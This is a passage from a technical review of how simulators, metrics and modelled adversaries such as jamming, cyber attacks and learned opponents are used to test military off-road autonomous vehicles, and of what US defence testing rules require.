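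Suppose jamming slows the vehicle from 4 metres per second to 1 for 100 seconds. It loses 300 metres. If it had stopped completely for 75 seconds, it would have lost the same distance but had a shorter recovery time. Which response is better depends on whether an observer can see the place where the vehicle stops, and neither distance lost nor recovery time includes that. If testers report the loss as a share of normal progress, they can make it look smaller by choosing a longer period. A loss of 300 metres is 12.5% of normal progress over ten minutes, but only 2.5% over the whole mission.

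### Coverage

Coverage is the share of the stated conditions that the tests include. Samak, Samak and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Digital Engineering Approach to Verification & Validation*, covered every combination on a short list. The team, from Clemson University, the software company MathWorks and the US Army's vehicle research centre, simulated a light off-road vehicle that has to brake when a herd of animals blocks a forest road. They built two versions each of the object detector, the braking logic and the speed controller, giving eight versions of the software. They ran each version at four times of day and in four types of weather, for a total of 128 cases.

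The vehicle had to meet four requirements: detect objects more than once during the run, keep its average speed error within 1 metre per second, avoid all collisions, and keep its peak jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) below 6 metres per second cubed for passenger comfort. The table gives the share of cases that met each requirement, for all cases and for each speed controller. The crude controller applies either a fixed throttle or a fixed brake, while the smooth one adjusts its commands gradually.

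| Requirement | All 128 cases | Crude controller | Smooth controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 82% | 80% | 84% |
| Comfort | 41% | 2% | 80% |
| Speed error | 20% | 6% | 34% |
| No collision | 48% | 61% | 34% |
| All four | 9% | 2% | 16% |

Only 11 of the 128 cases met all four requirements, and none of those took place at 4 pm or midnight. Samak and colleagues write that the primary objectives, detection and safety, "were met in most cases". That is wrong for safety, since by their own figures the vehicle avoided a collision in only 61 of the 128 cases.

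The results also depend heavily on how each requirement is worded. At 10 am and 1 pm, all 64 cases passed the detection requirement, but the vehicle still had a collision in 16 of them. Two detections are enough to pass, even if they come too late for the vehicle to stop. The combined score, which counts the cases that met all four requirements, ranks the smooth controller far above the crude one, even though the smooth controller has a collision in about two thirds of its cases. Samak and colleagues point out that the crude controller is much safer. Hard braking can break a comfort limit but save the vehicle, and an unmanned scout has no passengers to keep comfortable.

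The share of cases without a collision was similar in every type of weather, between 44% and 50%. This may reflect the simulator's limits more than the vehicle's ability to handle bad weather. The paper's equations for tyre force depend on how much the tyre slips and contain no term for weather, so the simulated snow may have obscured the camera's view without making the road slippery.

The study was meant as a simple demonstration of a testing method, and it succeeded in that the software generated, ran and scored every case automatically. But complete coverage here means every combination of four weather types and four times, on one road, with one emergency and no adversary. The researchers did not compare the results with field runs.

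Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical as the list grows. Ten conditions with four settings each give more than a million combinations (4¹⁰). Testers can instead choose a few dozen runs that together include every pair of settings, such as fog with jamming and jamming with a full load. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lists this kind of method, called combinatorial testing, as an option. Covering all pairs can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as fog, jamming and wet clay. Even testing every combination would not cover a condition that nobody listed, such as a ditch hidden under grass.

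### How many runs are enough

The 128 cases give a thinner record than the number suggests, because an army would use only one of the eight versions of the software, and each version drove just 16 times. Even a perfect record would prove little. If a vehicle fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with such a record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

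*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a vehicle completes 16 field runs without failing, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 17%. After 30 runs without a failure the limit is 9.5%, so the vehicle may still fail about once in ten runs. For *n* runs without a failure, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. Testers need 299 such runs to bring it down to 1%. If one of 30 runs fails, the limit rises to about 15%.

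The invented scouting vehicle fails far too often for anyone to expect 30 perfect missions, so here the formula is more useful for events that should almost never happen, like rolling over or hitting a person. The formula also assumes that each run is an independent random sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet in service. Thirty laps of one track on one dry afternoon are closer to a single test repeated thirty times. The assumption also fails when there is an opponent, because an opponent does not choose conditions at random.

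Measures built from two success rates need even more runs, because chance affects both rates. If the invented vehicle's 92% and 69% each came from 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its retained performance would be about 0.65 to 0.87. With 1,000 runs each, it would narrow to about 0.72 to 0.78. Extra simulated runs only make the estimate of simulated performance more precise. Estimating field performance from simulated and real runs together is a separate problem.

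### What the US rules ask for

American rules deal with some of these weaknesses by fixing in advance who sets the criteria and which data they may use. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) governs operational testing, which checks whether a system does its job in realistic use, and live-fire testing, which measures how well it survives attack and how much damage it can do. Two manuals issued with it in December 2024 give the details.

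The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) covers simulations whose results replace live data that tests would otherwise require. Such a simulation needs accreditation, an official decision that it is acceptable for one stated use. An independent test organisation makes this decision and must set its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. A simulator accredited for comparing planners would need a new review before anyone used it to forecast success in combat. Engineers may not validate a simulation with the data they used to build or tune it. They must also list any conditions they did not vary that could significantly affect the results, which would reveal, for example, that simulated snow does not make the road slippery. On sample size, the manual distinguishes random error, which more runs reduce, from systematic error, which does not shrink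 with more runs, and asks for estimates of both.

These rules are hardest to apply to the simulated opponent. The Department of Defense lists simulated threats among the main uses of simulation, for cases where testers cannot get the real ones. But it warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation, and testers tend to lack live data on how a real enemy behaves. The manual suggests substitutes such as expert review, comparison with more detailed models, and checks on how much the results change when the assumptions change. These can expose a bad model of an enemy, but they cannot confirm a good one the way driving over real gravel can confirm a friction value.

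The other manual, on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires a set of test data that the developers never see. This set must represent real operations and include examples unlike those used in training. For a vehicle, the equivalent is a reserve of secret scenarios, which would also reduce optimisation bias. Live-fire tests must include attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or deceiving its sensors. The Department of Defense gives accuracy, precision and recall as examples of measures and leaves programmes to work out others for their own missions. Those three measure how well software labels things, not how long a jammed vehicle takes to recover.

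The manual concentrates on supervised learning, where software learns from labelled examples, and expressly excludes reinforcement learning, where it learns by trial and error from rewards. This is a large omission because reinforcement learning is a standard way to train a driving policy in a simulator, so the manual leaves out some of the software most exposed to the sim-to-real gap. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for such systems mature. It has meanwhile issued another manual, on cyber testing during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*).

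Armed vehicles are also subject to the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), on autonomy in weapon systems. The official summary, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, says that a weapon system must have demonstrated its performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". The directive would not cover the invented scout unless the army mounted a weapon on it.

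That directive is due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hurried revision and asked what would protect soldiers if the new version shortened testing. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. By then a Senate panel had also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), though a panel's approval does not make them law. The 90 days ran out in early September, and no published replacement had been found by the start of December 2026, so anyone planning a test of an armed vehicle should check the department's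 official list of directives before relying on the 2023 text.

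## Choosing simulators: one detailed world or many simple ones

Once testers have specified the mission, the conditions and the adversary's abilities, they have to choose between one detailed simulator and many simple ones. A detailed simulator reproduces a single type of terrain as closely as possible, down to individual stems of grass. Simple simulators are each inaccurate in their own way but fast enough for millions of runs. Detail matters because a simulation cannot reveal a failure if it leaves out the cause. But detailed worlds are slow to build and run, and software that trains in only one of them may learn its quirks.

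The case for simple simulators is based mostly on training, where an unrealistic simulator is good enough if the software drives well afterwards. Testers need accurate results for one particular vehicle, so the argument could be correct and still be a poor guide for them.

### What a detailed simulator models

MAVS, the Mississippi State University simulator, was an early attempt to get lidar right in vegetation. A laser beam widens as it travels. By the figures that Goodin, Doude and colleagues (2018), in *Enabling Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, give for one common lidar, the spot is about 10 centimetres wide at 30 metres, so it can fall partly on a grass stem and partly on the tree trunk behind. MAVS therefore traces nine rays for each pulse. A ray that hits something returns with intensity

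*I* = *ρ* cos *θ*

where *ρ* is the reflectance of the surface, from 0 to 1, and *θ* is the angle between the ray and a line perpendicular to the surface. The simulator then reports the nearest, strongest or farthest reflection, depending on the sensor's setting. This is the setting that mattered so much on the dusty dump truck. MAVS represents dust as a cloud of particles, with optical properties from laboratory measurements.

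The lidar model is detailed, but the evidence for it is limited. Goodin and colleagues made three comparisons and described the agreement as qualitative. One comparison simulated a row of rods in front of a board. In an earlier laboratory experiment, a real lidar reported false points between the rods and the board when the gap was under 1.6 metres, because it averaged the two reflections. MAVS also produced false points with a gap of 60 centimetres and none with a gap of 2 metres. However, MAVS averages reflections only within a distance that the user sets, and the team set it to 1.6 metres for this test. The match shows that the averaging works as intended, but not that the model can predict the behaviour of a sensor nobody has measured. For this reason, the Department of Defense has a rule against validating a simulation with the data used to tune it.

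The tyre model is also detailed. According to Mississippi State University's *MAVS VTI Model*, the simulator treats each tyre separately at every time step. It works out the load from how far the ground compresses the tyre, then the slip, then the force. On pavement, snow and ice, the forward force as a multiple of the load is

*F* = *D* sin(*C* arctan(*Bs* − *E*(*Bs* − arctan(*Bs*))))

where *s* is the slip, meaning the mismatch between the speed of the tread and the speed of the wheel over the ground, and the other letters are constants for each surface. *D* is the greatest grip available: 1.0 on dry pavement, 0.82 on wet pavement, 0.3 on snow and 0.1 on ice. Snow in MAVS is therefore slippery, which it may not have been in the Clemson team's 128 cases. On clay, the force depends on how hard it is to push a metal cone into the soil. If the soil is half as strong, the main part of the rolling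 resistance is four times as great, so testers need good soil measurements to benefit from the model.

Even this model leaves out gravel, on which the Zurich robot often slipped. It does cover sand, clay, pavement, snow and ice. Its published steps also don't lower the ground where a wheel has passed, so anyone testing a convoy would have to check whether another part of MAVS produces ruts.

Tuning a simulator to match one vehicle can introduce new errors. MAVS models an electric motor, but the vehicle that Carruth, Goodin and colleagues, in *Measuring the Influence of Environmental Factors on Obstacle Detection and Avoidance*, compared with its simulated copy had a diesel engine and a loose throttle. They replaced each throttle command *τ* with

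−6.01*τ*² + 8.29*τ* − 2.13

and treated negative results as zero. This reproduces the looseness, since nothing happens until the command reaches about a third of full throttle. But the output peaks at 69% throttle and then falls, and at full throttle it is only 0.15. The formula may work well for the level test lanes in that study. On a steep climb, the simulated vehicle would lose most of its power just when the software asked for all of it.

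### Computing time and the work of building a site

In 2018, Goodin and colleagues tested their lidar model in a scene made of more than 190 million triangles. The simulated lidar returns about a million points a second, and simulating 6.8 seconds of its operation took 4.7 seconds on 40 processors. At that rate, simulating the lidar alone would take 35 minutes for the invented scouting vehicle's 50-minute mission and 24 days for a thousand such missions.

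Processors have become faster since then, and testers can run many missions at once, so it is mainly budget that limits computing time. Mississippi State University's *MAVS Flyer* advertises thousands of simultaneous runs on a computing cluster. *Off-Road Autonomy Validation Using Scalable Digital Twin Simulations Within High-Performance Computing Clusters* (2024) applies the same approach to a light tactical vehicle in a photorealistic world, varying the weather, time of day and vehicle settings between runs.

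Building the world is harder to speed up. Mississippi State University's *The MSU Autonomous Vehicle Simulator* reports that MAVS can generate random landscapes with trails and vegetation, but copying a real place takes surveying. The university bought 50 acres with slopes of up to 60% for a test track. Its *Conversations about Automated Unmanned Vehicle Systems* explains that engineers there copied selected natural features exactly into the simulator. They chose features they expected to be difficult for a self-driving vehicle, which is sensible but leaves out difficulties they did not expect. An army could rarely survey enemy-held ground so thoroughly.

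### What RACER-Sim was meant to deliver

DARPA tried to remove these obstacles with RACER-Sim, a companion to its RACER field programme. In its call for proposals, *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), DARPA put the average speed of earlier military systems in complex off-road country at no more than 2.5 metres per second and described the practical use of simulation there as limited. It wanted simulators that modelled how a vehicle weighing several tons pushes through vegetation and soil, not just how the plants look. It also asked for camera blur from vibration, the depth and flow of water, and courses covering tens of square kilometres in which no two square metres were identical. The driving software had to adapt to man-made changes to the ground, such as trenches. That ability would be useful against an opponent who digs.

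DARPA planned a four-year effort and set aside about $6 million for the first phase. Because it expected very different proposals, it let each team define its own measures of success. This was a reasonable way to encourage new ideas, but it left no common measure for judging the results.

Duality Robotics and Intel Federal won contracts, according to DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022). Intel promised tools that could create simulated environments of more than 100,000 square miles, then methods for training vehicles in them and transferring the skills to real vehicles. *Duality AI to continue its work with NASA JPL in DARPA RACER* (Wessling, 2024) reports that Duality joined the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's team for RACER's second phase, to supply training data and virtual test sites from its simulator. This is the company's own account,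 and it includes no measurements of how well simulated results matched real driving.

DARPA confirmed in January 2026 that the RACER programme had completed its final tests, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). We can infer little about the simulators from this success, because the teams also had regular field experiments and more than 100 terabytes of sensor data from real driving. Searches up to early December 2026 found no published estimate of how much RACER-Sim had contributed.

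### The argument for many simple worlds

DARPA's TIAMAT programme, on imprecise and abstract models, takes the opposite approach and uses simple simulators. Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, argues in *A New Take on Modeling & Simulation for Improved Autonomy* (2023) that high-fidelity simulation makes software overfit, so that it learns details of the simulated physics that do not hold in the real world. Simple simulators also generate training data much faster. Training in detailed simulators can take months or years, and DARPA wants vehicles to be ready for a new mission on the same day.

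Noorani and colleagues propose training in many low-fidelity simulators and a limited number of high-fidelity ones. For this to work, the simulated worlds must share "semantic anchors", which are meanings that stay the same even when the worlds look and behave differently. Doors, for example, vary in appearance, but they all give access to a room. For a scouting vehicle, a hedge in one simulator and a wall in another could both count as cover from an observer. A user can define the anchors, or software can infer them from what it observes. They may take the form of logical rules, ordinary language or traffic laws. Because such rules are far smaller than a stream of sensor data, software that relies on them should have less to relearn in a new place.

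After training in the simple worlds, the programme's robot tries a task in a new real-world environment. The developers use that experience to correct their models and anchors, then train the robot again. If a vehicle kept getting stuck on ground that the simulator labelled passable, they could change the label or add a category for soft ground.

Anchors help only if the vehicle can recognise them through its sensors and their meaning holds where the vehicle is driving. If tall grass means "slow but passable" in every simulated world, an opponent can exploit that by digging a ditch in tall grass. Adding more simulated worlds with the same rule would only increase the vehicle's confidence that the grass is passable.

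### A robot dog, a racing car and no published results

TIAMAT has two challenges. In one, a four-legged robot has to understand instructions and find things in unfamiliar places. The first phase takes place entirely in simulation. Teams receive several basic simulators, including a grid world, and at the competition they get an hour to explore unseen indoor and outdoor environments before their software receives a new task. The second phase uses a real robot at an undisclosed site, where teams get eight hours of practice. Organisers also plan a matching simulation to measure the difference in performance between the two. The other challenge tests how quickly an autonomous racing car's software adapts at high speed, for example to a change in tyre grip.

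Neither machine is much like an off-road truck. Noorani and colleagues list measures for the robot challenge, such as how accurately the robot finds and locates objects and how long the team needs to adapt it, but none concerns an opponent. A vehicle crossing enemy ground would also rarely have eight hours to practice.

Noorani and colleagues described the programme's aims in March 2025 but reported no results. DARPA's programme page also lists none, and searches up to early December 2026 found none from either challenge. Some TIAMAT-funded research has appeared, such as *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), but that paper is about people operating robots remotely with help from software.

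Evidence from outside the programme partly supports the idea. *Abstract Sim2Real through Approximate Information States* (Deng, Li and Hanna, 2026) cites work by Truong and colleagues in which robots navigating by camera transferred better to the real world after training with a cruder model of motion. The advantage was clearest when training time was short. The cruder model may have helped mainly because it ran faster, which gave the robots more practice in the same number of hours.

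Deng and colleagues also explain that a simple simulator can fail because it may treat two different situations as one. Their example is a walking robot whose full state takes 30 numbers to describe, while the simple simulator keeps only its position and velocity. A robot standing firmly and one about to fall can then look identical, although they need different commands. The same could happen with two trucks at the same place and speed, if one has just swerved and its weight is still on its outer wheels.

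They solve this by recording real movements, putting the simple simulator in the matching state and giving it the same command. A neural network then learns to correct the simulator's prediction from the sequence of earlier states and commands. To test this, they trained software to steer a sliding point through a maze and then used it to control a simulated four-legged walker. The walker hit the walls at corners without correction, but with corrections based on the past it learned safer routes and succeeded more often. The method also worked on a real humanoid robot. These results support TIAMAT's plan to feed experience back into its models, but the method depends on having data from the real machine, preferably on the ground where it will operate.

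### Randomising the simulator's parameters

Engineers who are unsure of their simulator's parameter values can use domain randomisation, also called parameter randomisation, instead of building more simulators. They choose a range for each uncertain parameter and train the software to maximise its average score across those ranges.

Simulating a wider range of friction can make the software safer on slippery ground but slower on dry ground. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, the maximum safe speed rises from 5.4 to 8.9 metres per second as the friction coefficient rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Software that cannot tell how slippery the ground is has to stay below 5.4 to be safe across that range. Extending the range down to 0.1, to include ice, lowers the limit to 3.1 metres per second, even when the bend is dry. Software that uses a record of how the vehicle responded to its last few commands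 can do better by estimating the grip, although the first clear sign of ice may be a skid.

Averaging can also hide a dangerous choice. Suppose friction is below 0.4 in only 5% of training runs. Software that takes the bend at 6.3 metres per second slides off in those runs but saves time in all the others, so it may score better on average than more cautious software. An opponent who blocks the dry route can make the vehicle take a slippery one every time.

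Deng and colleagues also tried randomisation in their maze. The walker reached the goal but did not follow the path the simulator had predicted. They point out that randomisation suits simulators with roughly the right structure but incorrect parameter values.

### MILER: a simple map in place of camera images

Another approach is to simplify the driving software's input. *MILER*, from a team at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, gives the software a coloured map instead of images. The map shows the surroundings from above and marks the ground as drivable (such as gravel), semi-drivable (such as grass), non-drivable or unknown. The simulator only has to produce these maps, so it doesn't need to simulate leaves, shadows or laser beams.

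*MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) generated 3,800 such maps, each 500 metres square, with a technique similar to the one behind the landscapes in the computer game Minecraft. The simulated vehicle was a bicycle model, which reduces a car to one front wheel and one rear wheel. Training took a billion simulated steps and about 68 hours on a single graphics processor.

On a real vehicle, a separate neural network turns camera and lidar data into the same kind of map. The trained software then drives a virtual vehicle, still simulated with the bicycle model, and ordinary controllers make the real vehicle follow it. The team limited the virtual vehicle's speed, steering and acceleration to what the real vehicles could manage.

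In tests, the software drove two vehicles, weighing 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes, without further training. Each was to complete three rounds of a 3-kilometre track with hairpin bends, containers, barriers and short off-road sections with gravel or tall grass. The lighter vehicle completed all three in dry daylight. The heavier one drove on a rainy evening and completed two, then stopped in the third at a narrow gap it had passed through on the previous round. Its map showed the obstacles as larger than they were, most likely because of the rain and the dark.

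Steinecker and colleagues report that the vehicles drove 17.3 kilometres without human intervention. A tester who counts any 60-second stop as an intervention would record one, or about 0.06 per kilometre, which is still very good. Measured by mission, however, the vehicles succeeded five times out of six. Even if the rounds were independent, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 58%.

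Two further experiments show where the remaining errors came from. The team compared the two vehicles on a simpler paved track, first with their own maps and then with identical, ready-made ones. The average difference in speed fell from 0.32 to 0.15 metres per second, so about half of it came from perception. The team also sent the software's commands directly to the heavier vehicle, without the virtual one in between, and the heavier vehicle failed at the first bend and stopped in front of an obstacle. The crude vehicle model was therefore good enough only because the controllers made up for its errors.

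MILER is strong evidence that a very simple simulator can train a capable driver, but the same simulator would be a poor test of that driver. Its maps are always correct, so it could never have revealed the stop in the rain. The maps also contain no heights, so it cannot show a rollover on a slope. It has no moving opponents either, though the team plans to add them.

### TADPO: a detailed world and a different vehicle

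*TADPO* took the more traditional approach of training in BeamNG, a commercial driving simulator with detailed vehicle dynamics and damage. The researchers first trained a "teacher" to follow closely spaced points. A "student" then learned to drive with much sparser points, partly by trial and error and partly from the teacher's demonstrations. The student learned from those demonstrations only when the teacher's result was better than the student's own predicted result.

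In a simulated desert, the student reached the goal on 75% of steep routes, 85% of routes with obstacles and 67% of mixed routes, but these rates are for a different version of the software from the one used on the real vehicle. Besides changing the overhead map and the scenery, the researchers had the real-vehicle version choose a speed and a rate of turn instead of throttle and steering. They also passed the camera images through a vision network that they did not retrain, so the software received a list of image features instead of raw pixels.

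The real vehicle completed an 800-metre course at an average of 3.4 metres per second, though the paper does not give the number of runs. On a 120-metre course with randomly placed traffic barrels, it made 12 runs and covered an average of 71% of the distance. The paper reports no success rate for these runs, but if a finished run counts as 100%, at least a third of them failed, because nine finished runs would have brought the average to at least 75%.

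The speeds reported for TADPO and MILER are not enough to conclude that the simple simulator is better. Steinecker and colleagues list TADPO's maximum speed as about 12.3 kilometres per hour, against 33.6 for their own vehicle. But 12.3 is TADPO's average speed on the long course, and MILER's faster vehicle averaged 15.7. The projects also used different vehicles, sensors and tracks, and MILER had lidar while TADPO relied on a camera for its view ahead. A fair comparison would train the same software in both simulators and run it on the same vehicle.

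### Choosing by question

Testers can choose a simulator by asking which details could change their verdict and whether the simulator models them. Suppose the invented scouting vehicle finds its track blocked and takes a detour that adds 3 kilometres to its 12-kilometre route. At 4 metres per second, it arrives after 62.5 minutes. The real vehicle could be 30% slower and still meet the 90-minute limit, so a precise tyre model would add little unless the vehicle might get stuck or roll over. But if the detour crosses a ditch hidden by grass, a simulator that cannot model a hidden ditch will give the wrong answer, however accurately it predicts speed.

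The table applies the same reasoning to four questions about the invented vehicle.

| Question | Error that would change the verdict | What the simulator must model | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it find another route if the track is blocked? | Treating a closed route as open, or an open one as closed | Many layouts of tracks and obstacles | Tyre forces and realistic images |
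| Will it slide on a wet descent? | Too much grip, or the wrong load on each wheel | Forces at each tyre, on measured ground | Camera images, if the planner receives a correct map |
| Will it detect a ditch behind grass? | Lidar reflections that are too clean | Widening laser beams, separate plants and the sensor's real position | Engine details |
| Will it know its position after 20 minutes of jamming? | Position errors that grow too slowly | Wheel slip and the faults of motion sensors | The look of the vegetation, unless the vehicle navigates by it |

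Testers can rely on a simulator's feature only if someone has checked it against reality. MAVS, for example, models rain and dust, but Carruth and colleagues could not reproduce those tests in the field. Running a scenario in several simulators does not help if all of them leave out the decisive cause. Testers should then measure that part of the problem on real ground, for instance by driving the vehicle's sensors towards a ditch in grass, and simulate the rest of the mission.

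## Modelling the adversary

Simulated adversaries differ mainly in how much they react to the vehicle. A fixed disturbance does not react at all. A scripted unit follows rules written before the test, while a trained opponent follows a policy developed over thousands of earlier runs. A person controlling the adversary can change tactics during a run. More reactive adversaries can expose more weaknesses, but they make runs harder to repeat and results harder to explain.

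### Fixed disturbances

A fixed disturbance takes something away from the vehicle on a schedule. The simulator might withhold satellite positions from minute 20 to minute 25, delete half the lidar points or drop every radio message. Testers need to model only the effect on the vehicle, not the equipment that causes it. In *UC-PSRO* (2026), which simulates drones flying against air defences, a jammer is a circle inside which radio links fail. Testers can run the same scenario with and without the disturbance, so they know what caused any difference. Fixed disturbances are therefore well suited to measuring recovery time and checking whether a software change has helped.

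The main weakness of randomly timed disruptions is that they rarely occur when the vehicle is most vulnerable. Suppose a scouting vehicle reaches a fork halfway through a 50-minute drive and takes the wrong branch if it has no satellite position there. A two-minute outage that starts at a random time will cover the fork in about 4% of runs, but an opponent who has found the fork will jam the vehicle there every time.

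A simplified effect can also teach the vehicle's software something false. If the simulation models a jammer's range as a circle, the software may learn to drive just outside it, but hills and trees make the edge of a real jammer's range irregular.

### The Norwegian cyber-defence study

Random attacks are only slightly more demanding than scheduled ones, because they still take no account of what the vehicle is doing. In *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*, Madsen, Grov and colleagues (2024) used random attacks to train a software agent that repairs a vehicle's systems during a mission. They worked with a THeMIS, a tracked vehicle that Ukraine has received for evacuating casualties and clearing routes. They assumed that an enemy had already gained access to the vehicle through its supply chain and that the vehicle detected every attack,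 so the agent only had to choose the response.

The first simulator was very simple and represented the vehicle as a list of components that were either on or off. An attack flipped a random component, which could stop the vehicle. The agent could switch components on or off, or do nothing. One version had three components: the brake, the generator and the high-voltage system. A harder version had six, including the vehicle's heading and trajectory, and gave the agent extra commands to restore them.

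At each step, the agent earned one point if the vehicle was driving and another if it left the driving vehicle alone. It lost 10 points for making an unnecessary repair to a driving vehicle. When the vehicle was stationary, the agent lost one point per step, or two if it did nothing. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for running out of time.

Madsen and colleagues compared two learning methods. Q-learning keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and action, while a deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network. To succeed, the vehicle had to advance 800 steps within a limit of 1,800. They set the chance of an attack to 10% for these tests.

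| Version | Method | Training time | Average steps used | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three components | Q-learning | 26 seconds | 1,610 | −181 |
| Three components | Deep Q-network | 23 minutes | 1,587 | −108 |
| Six components | Q-learning | 29 seconds | 1,760 | −410 |
| Six components | Deep Q-network | 24 minutes | 1,742 | −262 |

Madsen and colleagues call both methods successful, and in an earlier comparison Q-learning clearly beat random choices. But they report no success rate. A failed run ends at step 1,800, so most runs could have failed and still produced an average of 1,760. The number of runs behind the averages is also unclear. The paper gives it as three, but three whole numbers of steps cannot produce unrounded averages such as 1,610.40.

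The next stage used the THeMIS's own simulator, which runs in real time. One run took one to two minutes, too slow for training, so the team transferred agents already trained in the simple simulator. Both methods also worked in this simulator, according to the paper, which gives no figures for this stage.

The team then spent two days with the real vehicle, the first mainly on debugging. On the second day, the agents' commands reached the vehicle and changed its state as intended. The vehicle drove off quickly and stopped completely, then kept switching abruptly between accelerating and braking as attacks and repairs alternated. It also paused briefly between receiving a command and moving its tracks, so it behaved differently from the simulated vehicle. The team did not measure how often the real vehicle completed its mission or compare the two methods on it.

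The study shows that an agent from a very crude simulator can send sensible commands to a real military vehicle. The transfer was fairly easy because the agent received the same kind of list of components at every stage and never had to interpret a lidar scan or judge a slope. The attacks were also simplified. In the THeMIS simulator, switching off the "generator" sent the vehicle a message to stop, and the team modelled the attack the same way on the real vehicle. The test therefore covered the exchange of messages, but not what happens when a moving vehicle loses electrical power.

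*Understanding And Preparing For Cyber Threats To Uncrewed Vehicle Systems*, from the MSU Center for Advanced Vehicular Systems, describes a project with US Army partners to simulate how ground vehicles physically respond to cyber attacks. The project also includes automated cyber agents and ways to help soldiers respond.

### Scripted enemy units

A scripted unit has a few modes of behaviour and rules for switching between them. An enemy patrol might follow a road until it detects the vehicle, give chase until it loses sight of the vehicle, and then search the area. Unlike a fixed disturbance, the patrol can expose faults that depend on the vehicle's choices, such as a habit of fleeing into dead ends.

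The rules also have to cover what each side can see and do. In *Bidirectional Task-Motion Planning Based on Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Confrontation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), two teams of simulated ground robots search, chase, escape and support each other. A robot automatically attacks any opponent that enters a sector in front of it and has a fixed probability of destroying that opponent. Obstacles block the robots' view but never their radio. A trained team won more than 80% of its confrontations, but its opponents followed scripts, so the win rate only measures how well the team beats those scripts. The researchers also demonstrated the trained team on real robots.

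*D4+* (2025) looks for ways a hostile driver could cause accidents among self-driving cars in stop-and-go traffic. The researchers had previously made the attacker follow fixed scripts. When they let it choose any sequence of acceleration and braking, they found dangerous manoeuvres that the scripts had missed.

A scripted enemy can also be weaker than its writers intended. In a trial with real ground vehicles reported in *Rule-Based Conflict-Free Decision Framework in Swarm Confrontation* (2025), the advantage shifted so fast that one vehicle kept switching between tracking its opponent and escaping from it, until the other team eliminated it. If an enemy unit gets stuck like this in a test, the vehicle being tested can pass when it should have failed. Testers can check for this by recording how often the scripted enemy achieves its aim against a simple vehicle with no defences.

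### How an opponent learns

Instead of writing the enemy's rules, engineers can let it learn them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, set out a method that later studies build on. The vehicle receives a reward at each step, for example for making progress. The opponent receives the same reward with the opposite sign, so it gains exactly what the vehicle loses. Let *μ* be the vehicle's policy, *ν* the opponent's, and *r*(*t*) the vehicle's reward at step *t*. The objective is

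max over *μ* of [min over *ν* of E(Σ *γ*^*t* *r*(*t*))]

where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E means the average over chance events. In words, the vehicle looks for the policy that does best against the opponent most damaging to that policy.

The vehicle and its opponent take turns learning. Engineers first hold the opponent's policy fixed and train the vehicle against it, then hold the vehicle's policy fixed and train the opponent. They repeat this until neither changes much. Pinto and colleagues tried this on simulated machines that walk, hop and swim, with an opponent that pushed on chosen parts of their bodies. They trained 50 policies for each task. On average, the policies trained against an opponent scored higher than those trained without one, even in tests without disturbances.

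The invented scouting vehicle shows how taking turns can go wrong. Suppose the enemy has enough observers to watch the track or a wood beside it, but not both. The current software always takes the track. It succeeds in 48% of runs when the observers watch the track and in 90% when they watch the wood, which averages to the 69% given earlier. The table adds invented figures for driving through the wood.

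| Vehicle's route | Observers watch the track | Observers watch the wood |
|---|---|---|
| Track | 48% | 90% |
| Wood | 80% | 38% |

If the observers start in the wood, the vehicle learns to take the track and succeeds in 90% of runs. The observers then learn to watch the track, and the rate falls to 48%. The vehicle switches to the wood and succeeds in 80% of runs. When the observers follow, the rate falls to 38%, the vehicle returns to the track, and the cycle repeats. If engineers stop just after one of the vehicle's turns, they will report a success rate of 90% or 80%, which would fall to 48% or 38% once the observers adapted.

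The vehicle can escape the cycle by choosing its route at random, with equal chances. It then succeeds in 64% of runs wherever the observers are, compared with a guaranteed 48% if it always takes the track. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, point out that the full objective lets each side choose at random among several policies, but that most research on this kind of training looks for a single best policy for each side. A stable pair of single policies may not exist, as in this example.

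### How strong the opponent should be

Pinto and colleagues set the opponent's strength with one number, the largest force it may apply. At zero, the method becomes ordinary training. If it is too high, the opponent can stop the vehicle from completing its task every time. Reinforcement learning compares better and worse outcomes, so a vehicle that fails completely in every run has little to learn from. In the invented example, this would happen if the enemy had enough observers to watch every route.

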